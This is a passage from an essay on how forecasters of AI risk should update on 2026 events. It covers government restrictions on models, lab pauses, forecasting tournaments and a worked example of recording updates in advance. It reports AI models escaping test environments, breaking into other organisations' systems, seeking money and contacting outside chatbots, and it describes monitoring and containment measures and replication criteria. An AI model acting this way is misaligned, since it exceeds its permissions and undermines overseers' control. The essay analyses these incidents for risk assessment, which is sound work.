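- Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing regime, in which developers need approval whatever the order says.
- Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees, and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.
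- Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without clear rules.
- Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) disputes that the order was a turn towards regulation at all, and sees the administration's usual preference for broad executive discretion.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "licensing". If the commentators dropped it, as Chalmers's test requires, they would agree on most of what happened in June. They could then argue about whether a company can refuse a government request in practice, which is hard to judge while the framework is secret.

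The June measures partly answer Mowshowitz's question about targets. They limited who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next one. They are weak evidence of what other governments will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a more precise question, whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected it late argued that companies would voluntarily restrain themselves, making state action unnecessary. The survey closed on June 10, two days before the directive against Anthropic's models.

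The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not meet the criterion, because Anthropic had already released the models. The limits on GPT-5.6 did apply to its initial release, but OpenAI had accepted them under an officially voluntary programme, so a judge has to decide whether pressure counts as a restriction. A forecaster who had promised to revise their views after a "yes" has seen two near misses within a month and may already have good reason to revise them somewhat.

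### How much could developers improve agents around existing models?

Mowshowitz asked how much better models like GPT-4 could become through fine-tuning, prompts and surrounding software "if we never trained a stronger or larger base model". Companies did train stronger models, so nobody can observe the answer directly.

AI agents have certainly improved. OpenAI used a team of 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. But those agents ran on a far more capable model than GPT-4, so their success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how OpenAI organised them.

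Suppose, for example, that GPT-4 completes 10% of a set of office tasks with the agent software of 2023 and 25% with that of 2026. A new model completes 40% with the old software and 80% with the new. The overall improvement is 70 percentage points, from 10% to 80%, but the answer to Mowshowitz's question is 15 points, GPT-4's gain from the newer software. To settle the question, researchers would have to keep an old model unchanged and retest it every year with the best software available.

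Two related questions have clearer answers. One is how much of this hidden ability developers would anticipate when they tested for safety. They did not anticipate all of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Anthropic's tests also missed the behaviour behind its incidents.

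The other question is whether the know-how for building agents would soon be "in the hands of essentially anyone". Knowing how to organise 10,000 agents doesn't much help someone who can't pay to run them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives larger teams of agents as one reason for stricter controls on research than on public products.

The main question is therefore only partly settled. Barnett had expected large-scale training to overcome agents' weaknesses within a few years, and he could say that it largely has. Erdil could reply that a computer can check a mathematical proof, and that a team of agents that finds one may still be poor at running an office.

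### Would laboratories slow down?

*The Crux List* has no entry directly on this question. The closest is whether AI laboratories would change their behaviour after a warning shot, and whether the changes would meaningfully reduce the chance of doom.

OpenAI did adjust its training plans. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable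 models until October 1.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The company now relies on containment and monitoring during research because, it says, alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

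The releases still continued. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, only weeks after reporting early evidence that Astra might reach its highest category of hacking ability. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that same week that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies had all settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, but by September it was calling for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing. OpenAI also wants governments to help, and in *Democratic governance of frontier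 AI, part II* it promised detailed proposals.

Whether the laboratories slowed down depends on what slowing down means. If it means that a leading company paused some of its training, they did. If it means that models improved more slowly than a year earlier, Anthropic did not, since METR found its models improving about twice as fast. If it means that models improved more slowly than they would have without the new precautions, OpenAI probably did. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

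An optimist can conclude that companies stop when they find a serious problem, while a pessimist can answer that OpenAI launched Astra less than a month after announcing its two-week pause. People still disagree about whether these adjustments make a catastrophe less likely, which is the part of the question that matters most for a risk estimate.

### The evaluator question

The best convergent crux from the 2023 collaboration, whether METR or a similar group will find that leading models could survive on their own, has a written criterion and a deadline, the end of 2030. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on each part:

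| Part of the criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Copy themselves | Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone |
| Acquire resources | One model looked for money to pay for something its task required, and failed |
| Avoid being switched off | OpenAI's staff stopped the job in September; Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight |
| Outside a test environment | Models reached real systems, but started from tests or training |
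| An evaluator's conclusion | METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated OpenAI's July incident; METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's |

This does not meet the criterion. A model that breaks into a company's computers has shown one skill it would need to survive on its own, but it hasn't shown that it can obtain and keep the computing power to run copies of itself. The fourth part may also be hard to apply later, because a judge will have to decide whether a model that escapes from a test is still in a test environment.

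An unanswered question can still change a forecast if one answer becomes more likely. Yael, the concerned participant in the organisers' example, gave a positive finding a 31.5% chance and expected to put the risk at 30.5% after a positive finding and 19.4% otherwise. If the incidents raised that chance to 60%, Yael's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 0.6 × 30.5% + 0.4 × 19.4%, or about 26%. If Blake, the sceptic, also moved to 60%, Blake's estimate would rise from 0.20% to 0.21%, so the two would be further apart on the risk even though they agreed about the crux.

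### How accurate the tournament's forecasts were

The persuasion tournament provides a larger set of answers. By mid-2025, events had resolved 38 of its 172 questions. They included four AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
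| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They overestimated progress in green technology, where the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

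Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the rule that the trend will continue.

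The correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so accuracy doesn't show whose risk estimates to trust. The Olympiad result should have surprised the superforecasters a great deal, but it bears on extinction only through other beliefs, such as how strongly an AI's skill at mathematics predicts its ability to take control. A superforecaster could therefore accept that they had badly underestimated AI and still give the same 0.38% estimate.

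### How forecasts have moved since

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, and compares their answers with the public's. Because the panel can repeat a question, it can show whether views are changing.

In its first wave, in mid-2025, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated the question:

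| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the public fell behind and its gap with superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The panel can't show whether those who moved were responding to events, to one another or to something else.

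The two groups also gave similar dates for AGI, defined in the question as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The often-quoted median of 2050 (2047 for superforecasters) assumes that this happens. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would not reach a 50% overall chance of AGI until the late 2050s, because 50% is 62.5% of that 80%.

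Superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

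The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The pace of progress is a crux for a person with these estimates, and they should know the answer in four years. The table also comes close to recording in advance how the experts would update. When 2030 ends, the institute can ask the same experts again and see whether their estimates have moved towards the row for the scenario that occurred, if the panel can agree on what "slow" and "rapid" meant.

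Some experts thought early disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so the summer's incidents might have reassured some experts and alarmed others. But the survey closed before the companies disclosed those incidents. The table also covers only experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters' views on catastrophe have moved closer to theirs.

### Why an answer may change nobody

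People can reinterpret an event until it fits what they already believed. One person sees a configuration mistake and another sees an alignment failure in the same break-in. Anthropic's change of mind shows that a sincere first interpretation can be wrong. That change took weeks of extra experiments, which most people who follow the news will never run.

The standard of comparison can also change, sometimes for good reasons. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored only 17% of the predicted pace. A post on Second Thoughts treated this speed-up as the most important part of their forecast. In comments under the post, both replied that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and that the rise after that was close to what they had expected.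 They had disclosed the revised estimate when they published the grades. Because nobody can observe the speed-up directly, a critic and a defender can each choose the comparison that suits them.

Sometimes events answer a question that was never a crux for one side. Kokotajlo also pointed out in the comments that AI companies' revenue was now higher than the scenario had predicted, and he considered revenue closely related to what AI can really do. Another reader answered that revenue growth had nothing to do with the accuracy of the forecasts, because language models are inherently limited. No revenue figure could have changed that reader's mind, and Kokotajlo could have avoided the argument by first asking whether one would.

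Lifland expected plenty of evidence favouring one side or the other to appear before strong AGI. But he worried that "in practice people won't update", because there might be no obviously conclusive piece of evidence.

### Writing the update down first

Suppose that in January 2026 two friends, Mara and Tom, had written down a question. Will an AI company report by the end of the year that one of its models broke into another organisation's computers without authorisation? They name a mutual friend as judge and record their estimates of the risk of catastrophe:

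| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in January | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 30% | 10% |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 34% | 11% |
| Estimate after a "no" | 14% | 1% |

In July the judge rules that the answer is yes. Tom says his estimate is still 2%, and the record limits the explanations he can give.

The criterion made no exception for mistakes, so if he wants to dismiss the break-ins because someone had configured the test wrongly, he has to admit that he wrote a bad criterion and propose a better one for next time. He can't say that he expected this, because he gave it a 10% chance.

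He might say that the break-ins count but have nothing to do with catastrophe. But his January numbers implied that a break-in was 55% likely if AI was heading for catastrophe (0.11 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02) and about 9% likely if it wasn't. To stay at 2%, he now has to think a break-in was equally likely in both cases, and Mara can ask what he has learned since January to change his mind.

Tom could also say that other news cancelled it out, such as OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards. That is reasonable, but the news would have to be strong enough to bring 11% back down to 2%, a sixfold reduction in the odds. If he would have cut his estimate much less after reading about the safeguards in a year without break-ins, he is probably using them as an excuse.

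Tom can also check Mara's new estimate against the record. If she now says 45%, she has moved much further than she said she would, and he can ask her what else happened. If the year had ended without a reported break-in, both should have lowered their estimates, which people easily forget to do when nothing happens.

If Tom had never thought the question mattered, he would have written 2% in both of the last two rows. He and Mara would then have known in January that a break-in could not settle any of their disagreement, and they could have looked for another question.

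Tom still doesn't have to adopt the 11%. He may have written it down after a minute's thought, and participants in the 2023 collaboration gave very different answers to a similar question when they spent an hour on it. He can decide that his January figure was a mistake, as long as he corrects it in the record.
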